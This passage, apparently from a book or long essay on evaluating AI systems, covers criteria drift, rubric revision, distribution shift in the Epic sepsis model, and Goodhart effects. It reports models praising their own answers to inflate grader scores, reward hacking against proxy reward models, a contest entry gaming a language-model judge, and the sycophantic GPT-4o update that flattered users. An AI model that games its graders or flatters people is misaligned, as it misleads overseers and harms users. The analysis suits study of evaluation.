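Easterbrook thought that Run-Understand-Debug-Edit lacked two things that software engineers' iterative methods had: an initial model checked against evidence, and an emphasis on evaluating each version empirically. This matters for judging success because a developer who keeps editing until the replies look right, with no written requirement, cannot tell whether the program has improved or they have got used to it.

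Specifications also change while programmers build ordinary software. Swartout and Balzer (1982), in *On the inevitable intertwining of specification and implementation*, gave two reasons. First, the available technology may force a change. A stack is a store from which a program always removes the newest item first, and its definition sets no limit on its size. If the programmer builds it from a fixed-length array, it has a limit, which the specification has to mention. Second, an implementation can suggest improvements. A programmer who uses an existing pattern-matching routine for the search command in a text editor may find that it accepts wild cards, and decide to add them to the specification. Similarly, at the refund desk, the owner's policy would need a new rule if she found out during installation that her payment provider could not refund expired cards.

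Partridge and Wilks would have distinguished this point from their own. They discussed a 1983 proposal by Balzer and two colleagues, in which developers repeatedly revise a formal specification and software turns it more or less automatically into a program. They objected that the developers would still need a formal specification to revise. A specification that keeps changing can still be complete at each stage, but Partridge and Wilks were claiming that for some problems it is never complete.

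They conceded, citing a 1984 paper by Giddings, that the conventional methods might be unsuitable for much ordinary software as well. Partridge (1990), in *Is AI special in regard to its methodology?*, reports that the computer scientist Roger Needham compared AI with chemical engineering and found no real difference. If Needham and Easterbrook are right, the argument applies to any program that people judge by its value in use, not just to AI.

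### A comfortable room

Partridge and Wilks argued that because nobody can specify all the acceptable behaviours, adequacy must replace correctness. *Measuring Performance of Systems with Autonomy* (Meystel, Albus and colleagues, 2000) gives an engineering example of how much one can still specify in advance when the goal itself is unknown. It was a white paper for a workshop on measuring intelligent systems that NIST held that year.

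The white paper describes a system's test results as a *vector of performance*, a list of numbers with one entry for each output of interest. The specifications mark off a target zone among the possible lists, much like the owner's acceptance region for refund errors. Unlike that region, the zone has degrees of membership, so a narrow miss can count as almost acceptable. Somebody still has to decide what degree is enough. Meystel and colleagues admitted that they had not given much thought to how to combine the results of separate subsystems into a verdict on the whole system.

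A target zone can be defined only if somebody knows which quantities to list. In what the white paper calls a *closed system*, the user can list all the specifications as measurable variables, and an intelligent system would be excessive. In an *open system*, the problem is not entirely clear, designers cannot list all the variables at the start, and many emerge only during operation. The white paper says that the variables for autonomous systems are incomplete and their goals only general, but shortly afterwards it says that the outputs of interest are always known quantitatively. It does not fully reconcile these statements. They could both be true if designers knew which outputs mattered but not what conditions would affect them, though in an open system designers may know neither.

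The example is a climate controller. A simple controller keeps the temperature Θ and the humidity h within set margins, ΔΘ and Δh. What people actually want is a comfortable room, and comfort depends on the combination of conditions and on the time, t. Meystel and colleagues write the goal as

F(Θ, ΔΘ, h, Δh, t) ≤ ΔF

People like the conditions only if a function, F, stays within a limit, ΔF. In the harder version of the problem, nobody knows F, and the occupants could not write it down. The controller has to learn it by recording when the occupants switch the ventilator, cooling unit or humidifier on or off, along with the temperature and humidity at those moments.

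Although nobody knows the goal function, the white paper measures success by how rarely people need to adjust the system. If several users have different habits, the controller should minimise the total number of adjustments. A hotel owner might instead want the controller to use as little energy as possible while keeping the average number of complaints below a set level. The hotel could put that level in the contract before installation.

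These measures are proxies and could mislead. Guests may stop touching the dial because they are asleep, or because they have learned that it makes no difference. Minimising total adjustments also favours guests who adjust the controls often over those who are cold but leave them alone, so a hotel would be wise to ask a few guests directly. The white paper reports no trial of such a controller. One of its contributors, L. Fogel, also warned that a result may be very valuable to one person and much less so to another, which rules out an absolute measure of success, though the white paper leaves open whether intelligence could have a measure independent of goals.

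### Judging replies without listing them

The owner can treat refusal letters as the hotel treats comfort, by counting the letters that experienced staff would send unchanged. Let q(x) be 1 if they would send the system's letter in case x unchanged, and 0 otherwise. The share of acceptable letters is the average of q over all cases within her conditions of use. She can estimate this average by finding q for only a random sample of those cases.

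Suppose staff read 500 letters written by an AI system and would send 470 of them unchanged. That is 94 per cent of the sample, and the long-run share is probably between 92 and 96 per cent. If the pass mark is 90 per cent, the system passes. Whoever set the test could have chosen the judges, the sample size and the pass mark before the system wrote any letters.

A pass mark also makes adequacy precise enough to use. Karen Sparck Jones, in Partridge's summary of her view, distinguished the adequacy of AI programs from their correctness. Partridge and Wilks suggested treating adequacy as a lack of major performance inadequacies. But if nobody says what counts as major, a developer can call every failure minor. It becomes possible for the system to fail once the owner has named the judges and set a pass mark.

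Even this would not work for some problems. In "Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning" (1973), Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber described "wicked problems", mostly in social policy. These problems have no stopping rule like the one that tells a chess player the game is over. Planners working on urban poverty stop because they run out of time, money or patience. Rittel and Webber added that every attempt at such a problem has lasting consequences, so planners can't learn by trial and error without doing harm.

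A shop can set a stopping rule, because its owner has the authority to decide what is good enough and can test the system on last year's requests without affecting any customer. A city that used an AI system to decide where to put a motorway would have no sample of comparable past cases, and its residents would dispute the council's right to decide what is good enough. Run-Understand-Debug-Edit would not help the city either, since nobody can build the motorway, see what is wrong and run the program again.

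### What remains of the claim

For much of what people do with language, Partridge and Wilks still seem to be right that nobody can describe the acceptable outputs, before the system is built, completely enough for a program to check every case. The owner can define success without such a description, but she loses some of its benefits.

Testing a sample of letters does not guarantee that each individual letter will be acceptable. If staff read 500 letters and found all of them acceptable, the long-run rate of unacceptable letters could still be as high as 6 in 1,000. A shop that sent 1,000 letters a week might then send six bad ones every week. A proof that the system met a complete specification would have ruled them out. A random sample is also likely to contain few of the unforeseen messages that concerned Partridge and Wilks, so the owner should deliberately add some strange requests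 to her test and report those results separately.

She also depends on her judges having a common standard. If two employees each accept 90 per cent of letters at random, they will agree on 82 per cent, because both accept 81 per cent and both reject 1 per cent. So if two real employees each accept 90 per cent and agree on 82 per cent, their agreement is no evidence of a shared standard. Before relying on their verdicts, she should have them judge the same letters separately and check whether they agree more often than they would by chance.

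Even when the judges agree, much of their standard remains unwritten. The owner can tell a developer that the letters must be ones her staff would send, but she can't list everything that would make them refuse to send one. The standard may change if two of the six staff leave, even if no document does. It may also change while the same people are reading, since experiments have found that people revise their criteria as they grade a system's outputs.

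## How people's criteria change once they see the system's outputs

*Criteria drift* is a change in people's criteria caused by seeing and grading a system's outputs. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) introduced the term in *Who Validates the Validators?*, after watching people use EvalGen, their tool for helping developers write automatic checks for a language model's output. The user lists criteria, or edits a list that a model suggests, and grades a sample of outputs as good or bad. While the user grades, a model drafts several versions of a check for each criterion, either as a short program or as instructions for another model that judges the output. EvalGen keeps the version whose results best match the user's grades.

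### Criteria that emerged during grading

Nine people who had built products with language models tried the tool for up to 40 minutes. The researchers gave them a system, based on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, that read 100 tweets and listed up to three well-known people, companies or other entities in each. Its instructions included a rule against extracting hashtags as entities.

Five of the nine wanted to add criteria when they saw a type of bad output they had not expected. The same five also reinterpreted their existing criteria. For example, two of them had a criterion that the entities must be proper nouns, and at first they failed any answer that included something else. After seeing how much the answers varied, they wanted to require only that most of the entities be proper nouns.

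All the participants had a criterion against hashtags, but they did not all mean the same thing by it. If a tweet contained "#Nike", one participant wanted the system to leave Nike out altogether, while another wanted it to list Nike without the hash sign. EvalGen gave both of them a check that looked for the hash character, which suited only the second. The first worked out what they meant only after grading several outputs. "I think it's hard to know until you see it," said a third participant, who was unsure about the same question.

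A careful reader of the instructions could have asked what to do about "#Nike" before the system produced anything. The change from "all" to "most" is harder to interpret. The two participants may have realised that their first rule was stricter than they needed, or they may have lowered their standard to what the system could do. The study doesn't show which explanation is right, because nobody asked them to apply both rules to answers from another system or a person.

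Two participants graded outputs before choosing any criteria, but Shankar and colleagues report that even people who started this way kept refining their criteria and changing earlier grades. The recorded grades can also fail to show that a person's criteria have changed. One participant twice gave a bad grade to an output they did not think was bad, to be consistent with their earlier grades.

Shankar and colleagues doubt that the criteria would have settled with more time. The participants had adapted their criteria to the outputs they saw, so a new model or a reworded prompt could change the criteria again. They compare this to how teachers often update a marking scheme as they see common errors, and how new cases keep raising new questions for courts. They conclude that nobody can completely determine the criteria before people judge outputs, much as Partridge and Wilks had predicted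 for language.

The evidence supports a weaker conclusion, that experienced developers did not manage to define their criteria in advance for a task they had just been given. Shankar and colleagues acknowledge that the sample was small, that participants lacked time for many rounds of revision, and that the study did not cover systems in use. The owner of the refund desk has read thousands of letters written by her staff, so her criteria would probably be more settled at the start, except for faults that only a machine produces.

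Studies of teams at work describe similar practices. In *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026), a practitioner keeps a "big list of quality markers that I've noticed over time" and turns it into evaluation criteria. In *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026), experts made their criteria for a chatbot more descriptive as they reviewed them.

### Changed standards or noisy judgement

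A person who judges the same letter differently three months later may have changed their criteria, or may judge inconsistently. Suppose the refund desk's staff grade 100 letters in March, and in June the owner mixes the same letters back into their pile without telling them. The staff change their verdict on 12. If six letters went from acceptable to unacceptable and six went the other way, the changes look like random variation around an unchanged standard. If 11 became unacceptable and only one became acceptable, the staff have probably become stricter, since random variation alone would produce such an uneven split less than once in a hundred times. An even split can still hide a real change, for example if staff now care more about brevity and less about warmth, so the owner should also check what the 12 letters have in common.

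Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) used a repeated item of this kind in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*. They recruited 63 researchers from six departments at Duke University, who each completed two surveys, typically about three weeks apart. Each survey contained seven research ideas, six generated by an AI system and one taken from a published paper close to the participant's field. The published idea was the same in both surveys and served as a control, though participants did not know an idea would repeat. Participants rated every idea on eight dimensions, such as originality and clarity, and scored its overall quality from 0 to 10. This makes 63 × 2 × 7 × 9 = 7,938 ratings.

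The control idea's overall score rose by an average of 0.44 points (95 per cent confidence interval −0.12 to 1.01), which is not statistically significant. If nothing had changed, chance would produce a shift at least this large about one time in eight. The researchers repeated the analysis with several rules for excluding extreme values, and the rise was significant under only one.

Individual scores moved much more than the average. The intraclass correlation, which is 1 when everyone gives the same score twice, was 0.586, a moderate value. Zhang and colleagues put the typical error of a single rating at 1.585 points. The difference between two ratings contains two such errors, so a change in one person's score is clear evidence of a changed opinion only if it is larger than

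1.96 × √2 × 1.585 ≈ 4.4 points

A researcher who gave the control idea a 4 in the first survey and an 8 in the second could have applied the same standard both times.

The researchers also estimated how much weight participants gave each dimension when judging overall quality, and found no significant change between the surveys. A separate group of 24 people rated all seven ideas twice, and their scores rose by an average of only 0.13 points, which was also not significant.

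Zhang and colleagues found that individual scores swung widely between surveys, while neither the average nor the weights clearly moved. They conclude that standards drift, and they reject the description of human evaluation as "unreliable noise", but noise fits these results at least as well. Each researcher rated only one control idea, twice, which isn't enough to distinguish a change of mind from erratic rating. Using several control ideas over more than two surveys would help, because a changed standard should shift the scores of similar ideas in the same direction and keep them there.

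In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026), an expert divided three Sumerian myths into segments and labelled the function of each one, then repeated the task months later. The expert cut the texts in much the same places but changed many of the labels. Both readings went through much the same functions, but started them one step apart. Random slips would not produce this pattern, although a study of one reader can't show how common it is.

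When a developer tunes a system to people's ratings, a change in their standards can look like an improvement in the system. Zhang and colleagues fitted an AI evaluator to ratings from the first survey and used it to choose the AI-generated ideas for the second, from the same pool of 100 per participant. The newly chosen ideas scored 0.29 points higher than the earlier ones, but ratings of the control idea had risen by 0.44 points without anyone improving it. After the researchers subtracted each participant's change on the control, the gain became a loss of 0.156 points, with a confidence interval from −0.77 to 0.45.

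The results do not establish a gain from tuning, although the researchers describe the gains as transient. The interval is consistent with either a real loss or a real improvement of almost half a point. On average, nearly three of the six ideas were the same in both surveys, which limited how much the scores could rise. When the researchers left out these repeated ideas, the gain was 0.57 points before the correction and 0.12 after it, again too small to distinguish from zero.

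### Criteria revised on purpose

Some developers change their criteria deliberately while they train a model. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, receives a score for each, and learns to produce higher-scoring ones. For open-ended questions, the score can come from a rubric, a list of weighted yes-or-no criteria. In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025) give the example of a rubric for a question about how to test for carbon dioxide, which awards nine points for mentioning that limewater turns milky. An answer that adds an irrelevant remark about solubility still earns full marks, because the rubric's author did not think of penalising it. Models can also learn to praise their own answers, which often leads the grading model to score them too highly. Training a model to score well on flawed criteria can therefore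 reward the wrong behaviour.

Their method looks for such gaps throughout training. It collects pairs of answers to the same question, one from the current model and one from an earlier version. Another model lists the differences that the rubric does not yet cover and turns the useful ones into new criteria with weights. The method removes duplicates, adds the rest to the rubric that people wrote, and computes

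score = (total weight of the criteria met) / (total of all positive weights)

Criteria that describe faults have negative weights, so an answer that meets them loses points.

Rezaei and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, with and without the added criteria. They tested both versions on separate questions with human-written rubrics that contained none of the additions. On general questions, the version trained without the added criteria scored 61.0 on average, and the version trained with them scored 63.2. On AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a language model chooses the better of two answers, the added criteria raised the win rate from 46.4 to 55.0 per cent. After a correction for answer length, the rates were 28.0 and 30.4 per cent, compared with 28.2 per cent for the model before this training. Much of the uncorrected gain may therefore come from longer answers,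 which language-model judges tend to prefer.

Rezaei and colleagues also prove that the error in each training step has an upper limit proportional to the total weight of the criteria missing from the rubric. The proof assumes a fixed set of true criteria that the rubric can approach, but Shankar and colleagues doubt that people have such a set. In this method, a model proposes the new criteria, so they may not be the ones people would choose. *RubricArmor* (2026) points out that rubrics updated during training respond only to behaviour the model has already produced.

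Criteria used to train a system may also need to change for a reason that doesn't apply to criteria for accepting one. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric*, note that a fixed rubric can stop separating better answers from worse ones as the model improves. Their method therefore revises the rubric when scores stay near the maximum, because a rubric that gives every answer full marks can't guide further training. A shop deciding whether to accept a system that writes refund letters doesn't have this reason to change its criteria, since it only needs every letter to be good enough to send.

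People can also refine rubrics for their own use. Bai, Muller and colleagues (2026) built *iRULER*, in which a language model scores a text against the user's rubric, explains each score and suggests changes. It gives the same kind of feedback on the rubric itself, using a "rubric-of-rubrics" with criteria such as whether the performance levels are clearly distinct. In one experiment, 36 people designed rubrics from scratch. Those who used iRULER averaged 86.3 points out of 100, compared with 79.7 for those who saw scores without explanations and 78.4 for those who received only an overall score and general comments.

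In another experiment, 48 people revised essays with the same three kinds of feedback, under a rubric they could not change. Essays improved by 30.8 points with iRULER, 23.8 with unexplained rubric scores and 16.2 with general comments. The difference between iRULER and unexplained scores was not statistically significant, but it was when a model scored the essays without the rubric.

Only six people in Bai and colleagues' study went through the full cycle of writing, using and revising a rubric, with an average of 1.9 rounds of revision. One noticed that a criterion for organisation was also measuring grammar, and narrowed it to structure. Another found it overwhelming to judge the rubric and the essay at once. Scores rose by 7.5 points for the rubrics and 10.5 for the texts, but there was no comparison group, so it is unclear whether revising the rubrics helped. A language model did the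 scoring. Two experts closely agreed with its total scores for essays, but experts did not check its scores for rubrics.

### Revising criteria without fitting them to the system

An owner who revises her criteria while reading a system's outputs may end up describing what the system already does. She also loses the ability to compare results over time unless she records which version of the criteria produced each one. Suppose version 1 is her original criterion for refusal letters, that experienced staff would send them unchanged, and version 2 adds her rule against unwarranted apologies. Staff grade 500 letters from the old system and 500 from an improved one under both versions:

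| Letters from | Acceptable under version 1 | Acceptable under version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 94% | 88% |
| New system | 95% | 92% |

The new system does better than the old one under either version of the criterion. But if the owner compared the old system's original result, 94 per cent, with the new system's result under the new criterion, 92 per cent, she would conclude that the system had got worse. She can see the improvement only because she kept the old letters and had staff regrade them. Regrading also shows her which letters' verdicts changed, so she can check that they fail under version 2 for the reason she intended.

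The maintainers of τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, changed the criteria for 14 of 50 airline tasks. In *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, Liu (2026) regraded 800 saved attempts under the new criteria, and 77 verdicts changed, some from fail to pass and some from pass to fail. The models' scores moved by between −7 and +2.5 percentage points, and two models swapped places in the ranking.

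Regrading can also go wrong. For four files of telecom tasks, the regrading program misread how the attempts had been recorded and left out tools that the simulated customer needed. The scores fell by 59 to 82 points, but the program printed them as normal results. Liu recommends recording the exact version of the grader and publishing what changed after each regrade.

Some verdicts will change even if the criteria stay the same. *RubricCraft* (2026) measures this by having an AI judge grade the same outputs three times under one rubric. The owner could likewise have staff grade some letters twice under version 1, to tell how many of the changes under version 2 are more than noise.

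It also matters who proposes the revisions. Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, asked language models to review rubrics for grading security reports. One rubric, written by a person, passed 97 per cent of correct reports before the reviews and 6 per cent afterwards. The model had added requirements that were not part of the task, such as advice on fixing the problems. Small errors add up when a report has to pass every check. If each of ten checks wrongly fails 5 per cent of correct reports, independently of the others, only about 60 per cent of correct reports (0.95^10) will pass.

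The models also removed useful checks. The researchers had used human verdicts to improve a rubric, which included a check for any other real weakness that the report should have mentioned. A model deleted this check as "vague". The rubric had caught every unexpected omission before the deletion, but it caught only 8 to 25 per cent of them afterwards.

Asgari and colleagues measure what each check contributes by dividing responsibility for every rejected report equally among the checks it failed. A check's share counts as credit if the report was flawed and as blame if it was correct. For example, if a flawed report fails three checks, each gets a third of the credit. Of 186 checks that the models deleted, 78 had caught a flawed report that every other check missed, and only two had any blame for failing correct ones.

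The researchers then tested rules for accepting revisions. The most reliable combination tested each revision on reports with known verdicts, compared the credit and blame of its checks, and protected the checks that came from human verdicts. It kept nine of ten rubrics within five points of their starting quality on cases the researchers had not used to decide which revisions to accept. Known verdicts matter because consistency alone can mislead. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) reports that clarifying a rubric without human verdicts made AI judges agree more with one another, but not with people.

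The owner also needs letters that played no part in the revision. She wrote version 2 of the criteria after reading a batch of letters, and the developer then adjusted the system to correct the faults in that batch. A high pass rate on the same requests is therefore weak evidence of how the system will handle next week's. She should leave version 2 unchanged, draw a new random sample of requests, and have staff grade the system's letters once. If reading them leads her to write version 3, she will need another new sample for that version. She should keep reporting results under version 1 for comparison, but they can't show improvement in a fault that version 1 doesn't mention.

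If she relaxes a rule because the system keeps breaking it, a fresh sample won't reveal that she has lowered her standard, because new letters from the same system will pass too. She can check the relaxed rule by asking whether she would accept the same fault in a letter from a new employee. She should also write down a reason for the change based on how she uses the output. For example, some people decided it was enough for "most" entities to be proper nouns. That may be fine if someone will skim the list and ignore the odd mistake. If the list goes straight into a customer database, the original rule may still be right, however often the system fails it.

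## Why a measure can stop tracking success when the problem changes

A measure can stop showing whether the system meets the refund desk owner's criteria even if she never changes them. The mix of requests may change, mistakes may become more expensive, and customers and staff may behave differently once the system is running. A measure can also become less informative because people use it to choose or train systems.

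### The mix of cases

A *distribution shift* is a difference between the cases a system was tested on and the cases it handles in use. Suppose the shop buys a program that flags possibly fraudulent refund requests for staff to investigate before paying. The program catches 90 per cent of frauds and wrongly flags 5 per cent of honest requests. The vendor added frauds to its test collection, so 20 per cent of the test requests were fraudulent, compared with only 2 per cent of requests at the shop.

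Of 10,000 requests at the shop, 200 are fraudulent, and the program flags 180 of them. It also flags 490 of the 9,800 honest requests, so only 180 of its 670 flags are correct. In a test set of 10,000 requests, it would flag 1,800 of the 2,000 fraudulent requests and 400 of the 8,000 honest ones, so 1,800 of its 2,200 flags would be correct.

| Measure | At the shop (2% fraud) | In the test (20% fraud) |
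|---|---|---|
| Frauds caught | 90% | 90% |
| Honest requests flagged | 5% | 5% |
| Flags that are right | 27% | 82% |
| Unflagged requests that are fraudulent | 0.2% | 2.6% |
| Accuracy | 94.9% | 94.0% |

The first two measures are the same in both columns because each covers only frauds or only honest requests. The share of flags that are right depends on the relative sizes of the two groups. A flag multiplies the odds of fraud by 90/5 = 18, so the odds rise from 2:98 to 36:98 at the shop and from 20:80 to 360:80 in the test. A vendor who advertises that 82 per cent of flags are right is reporting the test correctly, but nearly three in four flags at the shop will be false alarms.

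Accuracy hardly moves, so an owner who monitored only accuracy would miss the change. Accuracy is also a poor guide here because a program that never flagged anything would be 98 per cent accurate at the shop.

As long as the first two rates hold, the owner can work out how common fraud is from the number of flags. If a share x of requests is fraudulent, the program flags this share of all requests:

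0.90x + 0.05(1 − x)

If it flags 10 per cent of requests one month, x is about 5.9 per cent.

But the rates may change, because each is an average over different kinds of request. Suppose the program catches 95 per cent of frauds that use faked photographs of damage, but only 45 per cent of those in which the customer returns an empty box. If nine in ten frauds use photographs and the rest use empty boxes, it catches 90 per cent overall. If half use each method, it catches 70 per cent, even if neither the program nor the total amount of fraud has changed.

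An unrepresentative mix of test tasks can also lead people to choose the wrong design. *Evaluation Validity in Information Retrieval* (Thomas, Craswell and colleagues, 2026) describes an early series of web-search tests in which teams concluded that data about links between pages did not help and probably made results worse. Links are extremely helpful in web search, but the test tasks did not resemble what people used the web for.

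### The Epic sepsis model

The hospital warning system that Mondal and Bhardwaj cite for missing 67 per cent of sepsis cases was the Epic Sepsis Model. Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that can damage organs, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, which sells patient-record software, released the model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

In 2021, Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an external validation of the model, which is a test on patients whose data weren't used to develop it. The model calculated a score every 15 minutes during 38,455 stays at the university's hospitals in 2018 and 2019. The researchers compared these scores with the 2,552 cases of sepsis that occurred.

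The Michigan team's main measure was the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5, and Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the team found 0.63. When set to alert at scores of 6 or more, the model raised alerts in 6,971 hospital stays, of which only 12 per cent involved sepsis. It caught 843 cases and missed 1,709. It identified just 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time.

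Much of the gap came from how each side defined success. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model can do well on this measure by recognising patients whom doctors are already treating. The Michigan team used a definition closer to that of US health agencies and excluded scores produced after a clinician had intervened. Singh said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that its definition was not the one that matters to patients.

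Differences in the hospitals' patients probably mattered too. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) pooled three studies of this version and found an average AUROC of 0.65. In one of those studies, the AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72 across nine hospitals. It was lowest at the two hospitals where sepsis was most common, affecting about 12 per cent of patients.

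Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which each health system can retrain on its own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. Its AUROC was 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version. With the alert threshold at each site set to catch 60 per cent of cases, 13 to 26 per cent of the new version's alerts were right, compared with 7 to 14 per cent of the old version's.

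The 60 per cent figure excludes patients who developed sepsis in their first hour, before a blood count was available, because the model gives no reliable score for them. At Michigan, these patients made up 30 per cent of sepsis cases. If they are counted as missed, the model caught about 42 per cent of all cases.

The four sites also show the effect of the base rate, or how common a condition is. The model was best at telling patients with sepsis from those without it at MetroHealth in Cleveland, where its AUROC was 0.92, compared with 0.85 at Oregon Health & Science University. But only 20 per cent of alerts were right at MetroHealth, compared with 26 per cent in Oregon, because sepsis was less than a third as common (1.8 against 6.4 per cent). With the same error rates but Oregon's rate of sepsis, about half of the alerts at MetroHealth would have been right.

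Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of the definition in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. They ran the second version of Epic's model on 198,494 hospital visits in Massachusetts without showing clinicians the scores, then compared the same scores with three standard definitions of sepsis. The AUROC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending only on the definition. Epic's own tests had given 0.84 to 0.88 with the definition that produced 0.89 here. Its figures therefore carried over well this time, when the definition was the same and the health system had retrained the model on its own patients.

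In theory, the AUROC does not depend on how common sepsis is, but it does depend on the kinds of patients in the groups with and without sepsis. In Dutta and colleagues' study, the AUROC for predicting sepsis within eight hours fell from 0.90 in the emergency department to 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care. Most intensive-care patients have abnormal readings whether or not they have sepsis, so the two groups are harder to tell apart.

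### The costs of errors

A change in costs can make a system not worth using even if it makes exactly the same errors as before. Suppose each fraud that the shop's program flags saves £60, and each honest request it flags costs £15 in staff time and annoyed customers. Over 10,000 requests with 2 per cent fraud, the program is worth

180 × £60 − 490 × £15 = £3,450

If a rival shop starts to pay refunds instantly, customers whose requests are held up may be more likely to leave. If this raises the cost of a wrong flag to £25, the program loses the shop £1,450 over the same requests. If a right flag saves b and a wrong one costs c, flagging pays only when the share of flags that are right exceeds c/(b + c). The higher cost raises this threshold from 20 to 29 per cent, while the share of the program's flags that are right is still 27 per cent.

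Like accuracy, many standard measures could not show this change. One of them, F1, combines the share of flags that are right with the share of frauds caught:

F1 = 2 × frauds flagged / (2 × frauds flagged + wrong flags + missed frauds)

If the numbers of wrong flags and missed frauds are swapped, F1 stays the same, although the shop's costs may be very different. Hutchinson, Rostamzadeh and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation Gaps in Machine Learning Practice*, examined 200 research papers on language and computer vision and found that most of the frequently used measures were similarly insensitive to the type of error. This may do little harm when researchers compare learning methods, but it matters more to a shop owner, who has to pay for the errors.

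Dutta and colleagues calculated the sepsis model's net benefit, which is the number of cases caught minus the number of false alarms, with each false alarm weighted by its harm relative to a missed case. The model was worth using only where false alarms did relatively little harm. A hospital might therefore find the alerts useful when it has spare nurses to check them and harmful during a winter when it does not.

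### Users' behaviour

People who want to cheat the shop will learn which requests get through. If they stop sending photographs and start returning empty boxes, the share of frauds caught falls for the reason already described. The record may not show the fall, because nobody investigates most of the requests the program passes.

Staff can also change the record the owner uses to judge the program. Suppose the shop records every refused request as a fraud, and staff refuse all the flagged requests that are fraudulent and half of those that are honest. The record will then show 425 frauds among 670 flags, and the program will seem to be right in 63 per cent of its flags instead of 27 per cent.

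Wong and colleagues considered a similar problem with the sepsis model. Their definition of sepsis required signs of organ damage and a suspected infection, and they counted a doctor's orders for antibiotics and a culture test as evidence of suspicion. An alert might prompt a doctor to place these orders for a patient with organ damage but no infection, and the patient would then count as a sepsis case that the model had predicted correctly. Recorded sepsis did not become more common after the new version was introduced, which makes a large effect of this kind less likely. But the hospitals had already used alerts from the old version, so some of the effect may have been present before the change.

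The measure can also understate success. If an alert leads to treatment that prevents organ damage, the patient never meets the definition, so the useful alert counts as a false alarm.

Hiding the scores from clinicians, as Dutta and colleagues did, avoids both problems. The shop could do the same by having staff investigate a random sample of requests without seeing the flags. The sample would have to be large, since 1,000 requests would contain only about 20 frauds.

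### Choosing the highest score

Suppose the owner tests many refund systems and buys the one with the highest score. On average, that score overstates how good the system is, even if every test was fair. A system can score high because it is good or because the test requests happened to suit it, and the top scorer has usually benefited from both.

Let the score be S = V + E, where V is the system's true value and E is an independent error that averages zero. If V and E both follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), then

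expected V, given S = average V + (S − average V) × var(V) / (var(V) + var(E))

where var is the variance, a measure of spread. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization (2022)* includes a proof. When the two variances are equal, the fraction is one half, so a system's expected advantage in true value is half its advantage in score.

For example, suppose the systems decide 85 per cent of requests correctly on average, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. The owner tests each on its own random sample of 320 requests, so the sampling error in each score also has a standard deviation of about 2 points. The highest scorer among ten systems would average 89.4 per cent on the test, but its true accuracy would average 87.2 per cent. With a hundred systems, those figures would be 92.1 and 88.5 per cent. Testing more systems tends to find a better one, but its score overstates its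 accuracy by more. If the owner used 1,280 requests per system, the sampling error would be half as large, and on average four-fifths of any advantage in score would be real.

This effect is often described as a form of *Goodhart's law*, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. The law comes from a 1975 remark about monetary policy by the economist Charles Goodhart. Manheim and Garrabrant called the version caused by random error "regressional". MIRI's *New paper* (2018) summarises this type and three others. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that this type may not be Goodhart's law, because the statistical link between score and value still holds. The owner can still expect the higher scorer to be better, and she can use the formula to correct for the exaggeration.

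The assumption of normal errors matters because it makes very large errors extremely rare. Suppose instead that one of the hundred vendors, no better or worse than the others on average, has accidentally trained its system on the test requests. That system scores 99 per cent and wins, but its expected true value is only 85, so the owner has done no better than picking a system at random.

*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) works out what happens when the errors also depend on the true value. If both are normally distributed and true value varies more than the error, choosing higher scores still leads to higher true value, although score differences among the very top scorers become less and less useful for telling which is better. In another example, very large errors are fairly common and tend to occur where true value is low. As the score rises, the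 expected true value then falls toward its minimum. Something similar could happen at the shop if the vendors with the weakest systems were the most likely to train on the test requests.

### Working to the measure

Selection can exaggerate a score even when nobody tries to raise it. In deliberate gaming, by contrast, someone changes a system to score better without making it better at its job. Thomas and colleagues describe a 2024 contest whose organisers used a language-model tool to judge search results. Two researchers who knew this entered a system that sorted its results by the tool's own ratings, and it scored well.

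The owner needs different remedies for the two problems. If a system won partly by luck, its score will probably fall when she tests it on a new random sample. A system built around the judging tool will do just as well on a new sample judged by the same tool, so she needs a different judge or a check the vendor does not know about.

Training can have a similar effect even when no one intends to cheat. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, researchers trained language models to score well with a "proxy" model and measured the result with a "gold" model that stood in for the true goal. As the proxy score rose, the gold score first rose and then fell. Independent, normally distributed errors can't explain the fall, because under the formula a higher score always means a higher expected value.

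The researchers attribute this mainly to answers unlike any that the proxy model had learned to judge. For instance, if longer answers were always better in its training examples, it would keep rewarding length after extra length had stopped helping. At the refund desk, a score that rewards detailed explanations might work well until a developer trains a system on it and customers start to receive three-page replies about small refunds.

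### ChatGPT's agreeable update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and began to withdraw it three days later. The update had made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, agreed with their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

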